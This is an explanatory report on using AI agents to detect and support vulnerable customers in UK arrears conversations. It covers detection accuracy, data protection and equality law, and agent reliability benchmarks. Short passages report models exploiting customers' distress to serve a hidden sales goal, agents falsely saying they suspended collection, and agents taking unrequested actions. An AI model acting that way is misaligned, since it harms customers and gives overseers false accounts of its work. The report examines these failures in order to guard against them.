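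To build a trained classifier, people label many past transcripts as showing vulnerability or not, and a program learns which patterns of language go with each label. The program then scores each new conversation, and the firm decides how high the score must be to raise a flag. The labels limit what the classifier can learn. If they come from notes that collectors made at the time, the classifier will learn from each remark a collector missed that such remarks do not matter.

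A language model needs no special training to assess whether anything in a conversation suggests that the customer needs extra help. The firm could include this task in the agent's main instructions or run a second model just for it. A second model is probably safer, because an agent arranging a payment plan may disregard anything unrelated to the plan. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) provides some indirect support for this. When users said something that conflicted with an earlier statement without pointing it out, models composing an ordinary reply rarely noticed. A separate check could still miss signs of vulnerability, because models asked to classify the messages also often mistook these conflicts for normal conversation.

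The wording of an agent's instructions also affects whether it recognises vulnerability. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) had a model play a debt collector and categorise debtors from their statements. The instructions warned the model that debtors might "exaggerate their financial difficulties". Some do, but a lender that gave its agent this warning would encourage it to doubt the remarks it most needs to notice.

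Voice analysis measures pitch, pace, volume and pauses, so it can't be used in a text chat. Signs in the account data, such as missed payments, a fall in income or a prepayment meter that keeps running out of credit, show that something is wrong but rarely show the cause. Electricity use is also ambiguous, since a steady load all night could come from an oxygen concentrator or a large fish tank.

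"My husband will kill me" is almost always a figure of speech, but fear of a partner's reaction to a bill can also be a sign of abuse, and even a perfect reader could not be certain which is meant. A human collector who was unsure would probably ask a gentle question, and an agent can do the same.

### How accurate is detection?

Developers usually report a detector's sensitivity, the share of vulnerable customers it flags, and its specificity, the share of other customers it leaves unflagged. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is also useful because it shows how much of the follow-up work will be wasted.

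Few results have been published for customers of banks and utilities. The closest comes from NatWest. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that questions the bank's customers about fraud, scams and disputed payments and directs them to the right team. A separate language model checks for signs of vulnerability and other reasons to end the chat and offer another route. Its sensitivity and precision exceeded 90% in all the main handover situations.

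This is encouraging, but the researchers tested the model on prepared trigger phrases, which are probably easier to recognise than a remark in the middle of an apology. They also gave no separate figure for vulnerability, and a customer who asks to end the chat is much easier to spot than one who hints at a bereavement. They then compared a language model's yes-or-no ratings of conversations with those of human experts. For empathy and frustration, the two agreed only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

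There seems to be no comparable published result for energy or water. Call Centre Helper's *Top tips for supporting vulnerable customers* describes automated scoring of 100,000 calls a month for vulnerability. This shows that the technology can handle the volume, but it doesn't show how often the scores are right.

Researchers have studied suicide risk detection much more thoroughly. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026) compared a keyword list with GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024. Trained raters labelled 171,468 messages, searches and other entries typed by 22 teenagers, and found 749 that related to suicide. The list and the model each found 86% of these, but 57% of the list's flags were right, compared with 36% of the model's, or roughly 490 false alarms for the list and 1,150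 for the model.

The list did well because the researchers had adapted it to teenagers' slang, and older lists without this vocabulary did worse. A bank could build a similar list from the phrases its customers use in arrears conversations. But a tailored list still picks up jokes and exaggerations. In one group of teenagers, these made up about a fifth of the suicide-related entries it found, and only 14.5% of the entries expressed genuine, current and active suicidal thoughts or behaviour by the person typing.

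For phone calls, the best evidence comes from a crisis hotline in Hangzhou, China. *Automating multi-label crisis detection in psychological support hotlines with pre-trained models* (Rao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used 1,057 calls, about half of which the hotline had classed as high-risk. A classifier that worked from transcripts correctly sorted 80% of the test calls into high-risk and other calls. GPT-4o, given a few examples and no further training, sorted 83% correctly. Methods based on the sound of the voice were less accurate, and adding sound to text did not significantly improve the results. A firm that already has good transcripts may therefore gain little from analysing customers' voices.

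Trained people miss many cases too. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) cites research on predicting suicide plans in which GPT-4 identified 62% of the cases and clinicians identified 53%. However, 70% of the clinicians' flags were correct, compared with 60% of the model's. A firm should therefore compare a detector's accuracy with that of its own staff rather than expect it to be perfect.

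Accuracy depends on which vulnerability the software is looking for. *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide* found that models reading patients' descriptions of themselves detected suicide risk less accurately than depression. The best model that was given no examples scored a patient at risk higher than one not at risk about 73% of the time. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that a model's performance varied with the risk factor a user expressed. So an agent that is good at noticing bereavement may be poor at noticing gambling or abuse.

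These studies are an imperfect guide to arrears conversations. People contact a crisis service to talk about their distress, while the woman with the £480 debt got in touch about a payment plan. Her remark about her husband was plain, but many customers' remarks will be briefer and vaguer than what people say in a crisis call. However, most of the models studied are older than those a firm would choose in late 2026, and newer ones will probably be better at detecting hints. A sensitivity and specificity of 90% would be a good result for a live agent, and firms should not assume that theirs achieves it.

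### Dialect, accent and second languages

A voice agent usually turns speech into text before the language model processes it, so transcription errors affect every later step. *Mind the Accent Gap* (Haq, Rudovic and colleagues, 2026) tested this at NatWest with spoken financial queries from people with different British accents. Existing systems struggle with Scottish, Irish and Welsh accents, partly because most of their training data is American. The more words the speech software got wrong, the less often the assistant used its tools correctly, with a correlation of −0.93 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The study measured errors in banking tasks, but a vulnerability detector working from the same transcript would have the same problem. For example, it could miss a bereavement if "he's passed" were transcribed as "he's parked".

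Hesitation is a particularly unreliable sign of confusion in people speaking a second language. *Beyond WER* (2026) cites research showing that learners use fillers such as "um" more than twice as often as native speakers, and that Whisper, a widely used speech recognition program, transcribes only 56% of disfluent words correctly. A system that treats hesitation as confusion would flag too many learners. If the transcript leaves out hesitations, the system would also miss native speakers who are confused.

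Dialect can also make models less accurate with written text. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took questions that models had answered correctly in standard English and rewrote them in other dialects. For Singaporean and African American English, accuracy fell by 5 to 16 percentage points on one test and 7 to 20 on another. The questions covered facts and reading comprehension, and some of the models were small, so the size of the drop may differ for a modern agent trying to detect distress. British firms would need to test their agents on the dialects their customers use.

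A good average can hide poor results for a minority. Suppose 500 vulnerable customers contact a lender, and 50 of them speak English as a second language. If the agent recognises vulnerability in only 30 of those 50 but in 420 of the other 450, its overall sensitivity is 90%, yet it misses 40% of the second-language speakers and about 7% of the other customers.

The debt management toolkit lists speaking English as an additional language as a cue for vulnerability in itself. Flagging this can help if it leads to simpler wording or an interpreter, but it can also distract from a more serious problem if the firm arranges an interpreter and looks no further. NatWest's fraud agent blocks messages in languages other than English as a safety measure, which makes the agent harder to manipulate. But customers under stress may well switch to their first language, and a firm could instead respond to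 the switch by handing the conversation to a person.

### Do people disclose more to a machine?

Whether an agent can recognise vulnerability depends on both the customer and the agent. One interviewee in the FCA's research, whom the researchers call Abigail, has paranoid schizophrenia. She found her bank's chatbot frustrating, then had to speak to three people before reaching one who took the time to help. She feels that staff "disengage" once they think she is hard to talk to, and this stops her telling people about her condition. She might tell a patient AI agent more than she would tell a hurried member of staff, if the agent could answer her questions.

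Other interviewees with social anxiety preferred to deal with firms online, and some customers described webchat that felt responsive and human. But people tended to trust a firm more when they could easily reach a real person, and some felt less able to explain their needs through an impersonal service. The researchers interviewed only 20 people, in early 2024, when a bank's chatbot was more likely to follow a script. A firm could get better evidence by randomly assigning customers in arrears to an AI agent or a member of staff, with an easy way to switch, and comparing how many in each group mention a difficulty.

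Customers have some reason to fear that disclosing a vulnerability will get them a worse deal. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models a hidden sales goal and found that 12 used customers' distress or financial strain to advance it. One model normally advised an airline customer to take a $420 refund, but when its goal was to promote a $150 voucher, it recommended the voucher on the grounds that money was tight. The firm's instructions caused the change, so a lender that wants customers to be open should be able to assure them that its agent has no such goal.

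### What 90% accuracy means for 10,000 conversations

Suppose a lender's agent has 10,000 conversations and uses a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity to flag vulnerable customers. The chance that a flag is correct depends heavily on how many of those customers have the kind of vulnerability the lender is looking for.

| | 5% need special handling | Half need special handling |
|---|---|---|
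| Customers who need it | 500 | 5,000 |
| Found | 450 | 4,500 |
| Missed | 50 | 500 |
| Wrongly flagged | 950 | 500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 32% | 90% |

The detector performs equally well in both columns. In the first, customers who don't need special handling outnumber those who do by 19 to one, so wrongly flagging even 10% of them produces more than twice as many wrong flags as right ones.

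The first column is closer to a lender looking for customers who need a specialist team. If staff spend ten minutes on each wrong flag, they will lose about 158 hours. The second column is closer to a search for any characteristic of vulnerability among people in arrears. Nine in ten flags are right, but they are less useful because the lender already knew that about half of these customers would be vulnerable. The agent also misses ten times as many vulnerable people as in the first column.

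When a need is rarer, an even larger share of flags are wrong. Rao and colleagues simulated a hotline on which about 1.5% of calls were high-risk. Their text classifier found 79% of those calls and classified 79% of all calls correctly. In 10,000 calls, it would find about 118 of the 150 high-risk calls and wrongly flag about 2,100 others, so about one flag in 19 would be right.

A low error rate per message can become a high one over a whole conversation. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages, and its mistakes are independent, a customer who sends 20 of them has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. Firms should therefore measure accuracy over whole conversations.

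Firms should be wary of suppliers who quote a single accuracy figure. If 5% of customers need special handling, a program that never flags anybody is 95% accurate. Firms need to know the program's sensitivity and specificity, and how the supplier chose the test conversations.

The firm can usually find more vulnerable customers by lowering the score needed to raise a flag, but this also means more false alarms. How low to set it depends on what a flag leads to. If a flag stops the conversation and transfers the customer to a queue, 950 mistakes are a serious burden for customers and staff. If it only leads the agent to ask whether everything is all right, most customers will lose a few seconds, and the firm can reasonably flag far more of them.

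### Designing for everyone, and asking

Firms can rely less on detection by making the ordinary service suitable for more people. *Making sense of the vulnerability*, by the design consultancy cxpartners, advises firms to establish an inclusive baseline first and not to make identification their main strategy. cxpartners sells design work, so it has an interest in giving this advice, but the argument is sound for customers in arrears because so many of them are vulnerable. The FCA also counts inclusive design as good practice.

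In the FCA's research, a customer whose hearing aid failed during a call was pleased when her bank began emailing her summaries of their conversations. An agent could send summaries to every customer at almost no cost. It could also explain every form of forbearance to every customer in arrears, give people time to think before a plan starts, and show a button on every screen for reaching a person. The woman with the £480 debt would then hear about a pause in payments even if the agent overlooked her husband's death.

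A well-designed standard service cannot meet every need. Even with one, an energy supplier may not know that a customer depends on an oxygen machine, and a lender may not know that a borrower cannot understand the agreement. The rules also require firms to look for some of these problems. Better design can reduce the harm when firms miss a case, but it doesn't remove that duty.

A more direct approach is to ask every customer about support needs, for example with "Is there anything we could do to make this easier for you?" Customers can answer without revealing a diagnosis or calling themselves vulnerable. The question may also be useful to the 19% of uncomfortable customers who did not know their provider could help, especially if the agent gives examples such as more time, larger print or a call from a specialist. The woman with the heart condition thought her health was none of her bank's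 business, but she might still have accepted a simpler way to pay.

Some people who need help will say no out of embarrassment or habit, or because they want the conversation to end. A detector can help the agent decide when to ask again in a more specific way. If a customer says she needs nothing and later writes "he always did the bills", the agent can mention that remark and ask how she is managing. This is close to what the toolkit recommends to staff, and it means a wrong flag does little harm. The CII's *Data infrastructure and governance required for AI vulnerability management* (2025) reports that participants at an industry roundtable thought AI should support human judgement, not replace it. Asking again fits that view, provided that staff deal with serious or unclear answers.

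Asking customers about vulnerability and detecting it from the conversation will tend to miss some of the same people. If half of the 500 customers who need special handling said so when asked, and the detector found 90% of the others, 25 would be missed. The real number would probably be higher, because customers who do not want to answer are also likely to give fewer hints.

For these customers, the best information may come from a relative or carer. The toolkit also has a protocol for this. Staff without proof of the carer's authority do not discuss the account, but they can record the carer's concerns as unverified observations and look into them. An agent that refuses to talk to anyone but the account holder would keep the account private, but it would miss these concerns.

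## May a firm infer and record that a customer is vulnerable?

A firm may usually infer and record that a customer is vulnerable, but it needs a stronger legal justification when the vulnerability concerns the customer's health. The FCA and Ofgem expect firms to look for vulnerable customers and record what they learn. Data protection law, mainly the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), prohibits the use of health data except under ten conditions, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, sets out in *What are the rules on special category data?* A cautious firm might decide that it is safer to record nothing, but its agent would then start each conversation without knowing what the firm had already learned about the customer.

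In a joint statement on 27 March 2026, the FCA and ICO (2026) said that data protection law does not stop firms from delivering good outcomes under the Consumer Duty, though firms must comply with both.

### When a guess becomes health data

The special categories of data include health, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation, but not vulnerability as such. Debt, redundancy, bereavement and poor numeracy are ordinary personal data, which a firm must handle fairly but can record without meeting a special condition. A note that the woman with the £480 debt has lost her husband is therefore ordinary personal data, but a note that she "may be depressed since her husband died" is health data.

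The ICO's *What is special category data?* says a firm is handling special category data if it intends to make an inference linked to one of the categories, or to treat someone differently because of one. The firm's confidence in the inference doesn't matter. If a customer writes that he sleeps until three most afternoons, that sentence is unlikely to be health data in a transcript. It becomes health data once a detector scores it for signs of mental illness, even if he sleeps late because he works nights. A detector that raises many false alarms therefore creates a lot of false health data, which the firm must protect as carefully as accurate health data.

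A firm does not need to infer a condition that a customer plainly states. The father's remark about his oxygen machine is health data as soon as he types it.

The EU's Court of Justice defines health data more broadly. URM Consulting's *Are you Processing Special Category Personal Data Without Knowing It?* reports that, in a case about an online pharmacy, the court held that data which can indirectly reveal someone's health is health data, whatever the organisation intended. The court's recent decisions do not bind British courts, but a lender with customers in Ireland has to follow them.

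A firm can reduce the problem by recording what the customer needs instead of the suspected cause. "Send a written summary after each call" is more useful to the next member of staff than "possible depression", and less intrusive. The rules on health data can still apply, because some needs, such as a request for braille, reveal a disability.

### Which legal grounds are available

A firm needs a lawful basis under Article 6 of the UK GDPR to process any personal data, and also a condition under Article 9 if the data concerns health. The joint statement lists six lawful bases that may be relevant and leaves firms to choose, but the ICO's *Safeguarding condition* suggests that "legal obligation" may suit firms in regulated industries that must treat customers at risk of harm fairly. A lender could point to the Consumer Duty, and an energy supplier to its licence.

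A newer basis, recognised legitimate interest, covers safeguarding, but few customers in arrears would qualify. The firm must have reasonable cause to suspect that an adult needs care and support, is suffering or is at risk of neglect or harm, and, because of those needs, cannot protect themselves. The bereaved woman would probably not meet this test.

For the Article 9 condition, the closest fit is paragraph 19 of Schedule 1 to the *Data Protection Act 2018*. It lets a firm use health data without consent where this is necessary to protect the economic well-being of an adult who is less able to protect it because of injury, illness or disability. The use must also be necessary for reasons of substantial public interest, and the firm needs one of three reasons for not relying on consent:

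- the customer cannot give it;
- the firm cannot reasonably be expected to obtain it;
- asking for it would undermine the protection.

### Why explicit consent often fits badly

A detector has already made its inference by the time the agent can ask for explicit consent, so consent comes too late, even though it seems the more respectful choice. A lender could ask everyone at the start of a chat to agree to a search for signs of illness, but many customers would find this alarming, and those with the most to hide would probably refuse.

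Consent must also be freely given, and a customer who owes money may think that help depends on agreeing. She can withdraw consent at any time, and the firm would then have no grounds for keeping its record, though it would still owe her the same care. A customer who cannot understand the request cannot give valid consent.

Paragraph 19 does not let a firm skip consent merely because asking is inconvenient. When a customer has just explained an illness and is able to discuss it, the consent step in the TEXAS protocol takes one sentence. A firm could rely on paragraph 19 for the detector's provisional inference, and ask for consent before writing a lasting note whenever the customer can reasonably answer. If the customer refuses, the firm can often still record that she prefers email.

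The Court of Appeal recently made consent easier to prove. In *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), a problem gambler argued that his addiction had undermined his consent to cookies and marketing from Sky Betting and Gaming. The High Court agreed, but the Court of Appeal held that the test is objective. A company must show that the customer took a clear action signifying agreement, and that the agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It doesn't have to prove what was in the customer's mind.

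The judges also made non-binding remarks that matter more for vulnerability flags. Lewis Silkin's *Consent is objective not subjective* (2026) explains that if a customer tells a company about a condition that casts real doubt on his ability to choose freely, his agreement might not count as unambiguous. Using his data might also be unfair if the company knew, or should have known, that something had compromised his ability to choose. A lender that flags a customer as vulnerable but keeps sending him loan offers because he once ticked a box would therefore be in a weak position. A lender that chose not to look for signs of vulnerability might be no better off, because the remarks also cover what a company should have known. The High Court has yet to decide the gambler's separate claim of unfair processing.

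### What the joint statement adds

Most of the joint statement applies existing law to three activities: supporting customers, sharing data and monitoring outcomes. When supporting customers, firms must be open about how they use personal information, keep it accurate, and hold only what they need, for only as long as they need it. They must also carry out a data protection impact assessment, a documented review of the risks, before any processing that is likely to be high-risk. A firm would almost certainly need one before using an agent to search every arrears conversation for signs of illness. The regulators do not object to such searches in principle, and give the example of a firm that analysed transactions and chat to produce a vulnerability "score", then used it to adjust the support it offered.

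Firms share information about vulnerable customers along a distribution chain, the series of firms that design, sell and manage a product. A lender reviewing a credit card may need only anonymised figures from the firms that sell it. Sometimes a firm has to tell a partner about an individual's needs so that the partner can meet them. For example, a debt collector taking over an account should know that the customer cannot use the phone, but rarely needs to know why.

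As an example of monitoring, the statement describes a lender that compared rejected credit applications with the support needs applicants had mentioned. Customers with mobility needs had a high rate of automatic rejection. The lender investigated, found that an automated policy was declining applicants whose stated main income was benefits, and reviewed the policy. It could not have found this pattern without recording support needs. The FCA does not expect firms to collect new data on protected characteristics such as ethnicity for monitoring, but they should use the data they already have where possible.

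The statement is reassuring about whether firms may keep such records but gives little detail about how. It does not recommend a legal ground for any particular use or discuss language models, which can infer things about a person's health from almost any long conversation.

### When an automated refusal triggers extra rights

Under the old rules, a firm could take important decisions about people by purely automated means in only three situations. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced those rules with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, fully in force since 5 February 2026. A firm may now generally take such decisions if it provides safeguards, but tighter limits apply to health data. The safeguards are required when a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person and no human was meaningfully involved in taking it.

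The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, gives automatic refusal of online credit as an example of a significant effect and says that freezing a bank account can be another. It does not mention payment plans, so whether refusing one has a significant effect depends on the consequences. If refusing £30 a month leads to default charges, a mark on the woman's credit file or a prepayment meter, the effect is very probably significant. If the agent refuses £30 but immediately agrees to £32, which she can afford, it probably isn't. Firms often can't tell these cases apart in advance, and the ICO advises them to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can confidently make the distinction.

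In the ICO's view, software that only applies a simple rule set by a human, such as which payment cards a business accepts, is not making a decision. A lender could argue that its twelve-month limit is a rule of this kind. A customer refused under the limit would then have fewer rights than one refused after an individual assessment. The argument is much weaker if the agent assessed her income and spending before offering £40, because it then evaluated personal information. The draft leaves this point open, and the ICO should settle it in its final guidance.

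A decision is solely automated unless somebody with the information and authority to change it is involved before it takes effect. Spot-checking decisions or having designed the system is not enough. In Mills's terms, a firm whose staff are only observers is taking solely automated decisions. An approver's signature counts as human involvement only if they really consider each case.

Where the rules apply, the firm must tell the customer about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) calls for an explanation of her own case, not a general description of the system. The reviewer must be able to change the result, so a staff member bound by the same twelve-month limit would not qualify. The firm has a month to act on a challenge, or up to three if it is complex. A customer in arrears could miss an instalment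 in that time, so the lender should suspend collection until the review ends.

A firm may not base a solely automated significant decision even partly on health data unless it meets one of two conditions. The first is that the customer has explicitly consented to the use of all the data involved. The second is that there are reasons of substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026) confirms that this restriction also covers guesses about a customer's health.

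This restriction can also apply to decisions that help the customer. For police decisions, the 2025 Act counts only *adverse* effects, but the rule for businesses omits that word. An agent that grants a 60-day pause because of "possible depression" may therefore have to meet one of the Act's conditions, as may one that refuses a plan. A lender could cite the FCA's forbearance rules as its legal authority, since the ICO does not require the law to mention automation specifically. It would be simpler to offer the pause without relying on a health reason, or to let staff decide.

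The ICO's consultation on this guidance closed on 29 May 2026, but in November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO also asked for evidence on AI agents by 20 November, which will inform a statutory code, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. The code is unlikely to be lenient about agents. The ICO's Richard Nevinson said in October that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", as Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*.

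### Adjustments a firm must plan in advance

In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires businesses that serve the public to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. A disability is a physical or mental impairment with a substantial and long-term effect on everyday activities, so it can include lasting depression. The duty arises when the usual way of providing a service puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage. The business cannot charge them for the adjustment.

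For services, the duty is anticipatory, which means a firm must consider what disabled customers in general are likely to need before any particular customer asks. An agent that closes the chat after three minutes of silence will cut off people who type slowly because of a tremor or need time to read. The firm should have foreseen this, and cannot defend the time limit by saying it didn't know about a particular customer's condition. It could let every user extend the time, offer a phone option for people who can't use chat, and make the whole service work with screen-reading software.

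None of these measures requires the agent to guess who is disabled, but other adjustments, such as always writing to one customer in large print, require a record.

### What the EU prohibits

A British firm with customers in the EU may also have to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if they materially distort behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The firm need not have intended the distortion, because the ban covers a system's effect as well as its objective. An agent that steered people in arrears into ruinous loans could fall within the ban, but one that noticed someone was in difficulty and offered a pause would not. The Act's original prohibitions, including this one, have applied since 2 February 2025, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg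 business federation.

The EU AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data such as a voice, so these rules don't cover a detector that reads only text. Since February 2025, the Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. A call centre may use it on customers, whom it has had to inform since 2 August 2026, but not to score the mood of its own collectors. The Act also classes emotion recognition systems as high-risk, along with systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The main duties for these systems will apply from 2 December 2027. A set of amendments called the AI Omnibus moved that date from August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

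### One flag, from conversation to deletion

Suppose a man who owes £900 writes to his lender, "I can't face opening the letters. I just sleep." The detector flags the message as "possible depression". The table shows how British law applies to this flag as it moves through the lender's systems.

| Step | Main law | Harm if the flag is wrong | Harm if the lender reuses it for pricing or credit |
|---|---|---|---|
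| The detector infers depression | UK GDPR, Articles 6 and 9 | A tired shift worker acquires a false health label | The label enters data that credit models also use |
| The agent asks how he is managing | Consumer Duty; Equality Act | He answers one unnecessary question | What he says to get help counts against him |
| The lender records the flag | UK GDPR rules on accuracy and data minimisation; paragraph 19 or explicit consent | Later agents treat a guess as a fact | Other departments can see it and act on it |
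| The agent decides on a payment plan | UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22C; FCA forbearance rules | He is denied a plan he could have managed | He gets a pause now but a worse rate on his next loan |
| A debt collector takes over the account | UK GDPR rules on fairness and transparency | The error spreads to a firm he has never dealt with | The collector's own lending arm turns him down |
| The lender reviews outcomes | Consumer Duty; UK GDPR | Comparisons between vulnerable and other customers become less reliable | Analysts see that flagged customers default more often and add the flag to a credit score |
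| The lender deletes the flag | UK GDPR limits on storage and the right to erasure | The label returns from a forgotten copy | A credit model trained on the flag keeps the pattern |

The lender can prevent much of this by recording what the customer says and needs. A note such as "Says he can't face letters; prefers texts; check again in three months" is accurate whether or not he is depressed. If the lender keeps a suspicion about his health, it should label it as a suspicion, record the source and date, and let him correct it.

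The lender would find it very hard to justify reusing the information to set prices. Paragraph 19 allows it to use health data to protect the man's economic well-being, and charging him more would harm that well-being. He also gave the information in a conversation about arrears, so using it for pricing would conflict with the rule that a firm must keep to the purpose for which it collected the data. If he is disabled, the Equality Act prohibits treating him worse because of something connected with his disability, unless the lender can justify the treatment or could not reasonably have known of the disability.

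Credit is less clear-cut, because refusing a loan sometimes protects the borrower. A customer who spends heavily during manic episodes may want his bank to turn down applications he makes at three in the morning. The bank can agree this with him in advance, record the arrangement and have a person review each refusal. He has none of these protections if the bank guesses at his health without his knowledge and rejects him automatically.

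Deleting the inference is harder than removing one field from an account, because the words "possible depression" may also be in the detector's logs, the summary written for a handover, the debt collector's files and the systems of the company that supplies the model. The lender needs a list of these places before it creates the first flag. It may have good reason to keep the conversation for some years in case the man complains, but it can store the record where neither agents nor credit models can use it. The flag should expire on a set date unless somebody has checked with him that he still needs the help.

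## Does an agent treat a customer properly once it knows of the vulnerability?

An agent can recognise that a customer is vulnerable and still treat them badly. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the automated caller that a Chinese online lender introduced in 2018 to chase late payments. In one sample script, a borrower says they are in hospital. The software replies that it is sorry to hear that, then asks whether they could repay now.

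An agent built on a recent language model would probably sound kinder, but treating the woman with the £480 debt properly is harder. The agent has to acknowledge the death, stop collection, avoid intrusive questions, find out what she can afford, offer suitable forbearance, record what she needs, and hand her over to a person if it cannot finish the job. It can go wrong at any of these steps, and the mistakes may be hard to spot in a transcript that is polite throughout.

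### The conversation, step by step

Suppose the debt is on a credit card in the woman's own name, and she writes at ten in the evening. (If the card were in her husband's name alone, the debt would normally be a matter for his estate, and the agent should not offer her a repayment plan.) A good reply begins by saying, in a sentence or two, that the lender is sorry her husband has died and that she doesn't have to settle anything tonight. Language models can write this easily, but they can spoil it by asking for her bank details in the next sentence or by claiming to know how she feels.

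The agent should then use a tool to suspend collection while she works out what to do. It might write "I've put everything on hold" without using the tool, or use one that stops letters but not the separate system that sends text messages. She would then receive a demand on Thursday, two days after the agent promised that she wouldn't. Guy (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on 507 business tasks and found that many failed attempts ended cleanly after the agent had made valid changes to the records, so the failure was not obvious from its replies or actions. Kundu (2026), in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, explains that the test therefore grades agents on the records they leave behind. A lender can apply the same idea by having ordinary software write the confirmation only after every collection system has accepted the pause.

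The agent needs some information from her, but it does not need to know how her husband died or to see a death certificate. It could ask whether anything is making the bills hard to deal with at the moment, and let her decide how much to say. An agent working through a checklist might instead ask about her sleep, her mood and who she lives with before offering any help. Telling an agent to be sensitive can lead it to make the opposite mistake and set up the £30 plan without asking her anything.

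That plan would be a mistake if her monthly income is £1,150 and she spends £1,135 on rent, food, energy and other essentials, leaving £15, half of what she offered. If the agent never asks for these figures, it will try £30, find that this exceeds the twelve-month limit, and propose £40. She may well accept because she is tired and wants to be finished. She will then be £25 short every month, and the lender will have a record of her agreeing to the plan.

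At £15 a month, she would clear the debt in 32 months if the lender froze interest. If interest continued at 2% a month, she would need 52 payments and pay about £294 in interest. A suitable offer might therefore be a 60-day pause and then £15 a month, with interest frozen throughout and a date to review the plan. The agent should also mention free debt advice, since an adviser could check whether she has missed a bereavement benefit. A poor offer could sound almost as good if the agent granted the pause without mentioning that interest was still running, or assured her that the plan wouldn't affect her credit file when the lender couldn't guarantee it. The agent could also describe six options in one long message when she is struggling to follow two.

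Before the conversation ends, the agent should ask the customer whether it may record that her husband died in the spring, that he used to deal with the bills, and that she would like written summaries. If the note read only "vulnerable customer", the next person to help her would have to ask for these details again. "Plan requested" alone would be worse, because it would give that person no reason to be careful.

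The agent has no power to approve a 32-month plan, so its last step is to hand the case to the specialist team. Because that team is closed, the agent should book a call for a time that suits the customer and keep collection on hold until then. If it transfers her to an unstaffed queue instead, the chat may time out while she waits.

The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed format for passing work between agents and people, contains a similar example. A customer reporting a car accident to a British insurer mentions that they were on the way to their mother's funeral. The agent flags the bereavement, which sends the case to a senior handler within four hours, however small the claim. The design attaches the reason for the transfer and a deadline to the case, though it isn't evidence that such handovers work. The handler for the woman in arrears would also need her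 budget, the promises the agent has made, and the decision to be taken. If the handler receives only "£480, three payments missed, wants a plan", they will begin Wednesday's call by asking how she intends to clear her arrears.

Small error rates add up over such a sequence. An agent that got each of the seven steps right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all seven right in only about 70% of conversations.

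### How reliably agents follow a firm's procedures

There seem to be no published results for agents that arrange forbearance for bereaved borrowers. The closest evidence comes from simulated customer service, in which a language model plays the customer and the agent has a written policy and tools for changing records. The best-known tests are the τ-bench ("tau-bench") family from Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. The early versions cover airlines, shops and telephone support, and leading models routinely complete more than 80% of their tasks on the first attempt.

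*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added a much harder version set in a bank, where the agent has to find the relevant rules among roughly 700 documents before it acts. An average task draws on about 19 documents and takes nine or ten tool calls. In March 2026, the best model completed 25.5% of the tasks at the first attempt. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* later reported 37.4% for GPT-5.5, and by December the top score in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* was 51.3%. The true best score may be higher, since Artificial Analysis may not have tested the newest models.

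The woman's case is simpler than most of these tasks, so her chance of poor treatment is lower than one in two. But as in those tasks, something the customer says partway through changes which rules apply. Sierra found that the strongest models searched the bank's documents again when a customer became frustrated or mentioned a medical emergency, while weaker ones stopped searching and kept to their original approach. A weak agent might therefore offer condolences and then carry on with the standard arrears procedure.

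Sierra also found that many models took the right actions and then added others without the customer's permission, such as filing a fraud dispute alongside a replacement card. An agent that closed the woman's online account because it assumed she could not manage it would make the same kind of mistake.

Most of these tests check only whether the records are right at the end. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also checks whether the agent took the steps that regulations and company procedures require. For example, some American banks require a customer who disputes a payment by phone to confirm the dispute in writing. The bank must tell the customer about this requirement and give an address to write to. An agent that files the dispute perfectly but leaves this out reaches the right result but still fails the customer. Seven models attempted 120 tasks each. They reached the right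 result in 69.3% of attempts, but they reached it and took every required step in only 13.8%.

| Sector in CXBench | Right result | Right result and every required step |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 94.3% | 5.7% |
| Utilities | 75.7% | 26.4% |
| All six sectors | 69.3% | 13.8% |

These figures do not mean that 86% of customers would come to harm, because one minor omission was enough to fail a conversation. The rules were also American, and the researchers did not test the most capable models of late 2026. Another language model did much of the marking, although a human expert who reviewed 120 conversations agreed with about 95% of its fails. Even so, the gap in banking is large enough to worry a lender. A manager looking at the woman's account would see an agreed plan, but nothing to show that the agent never mentioned a pause.

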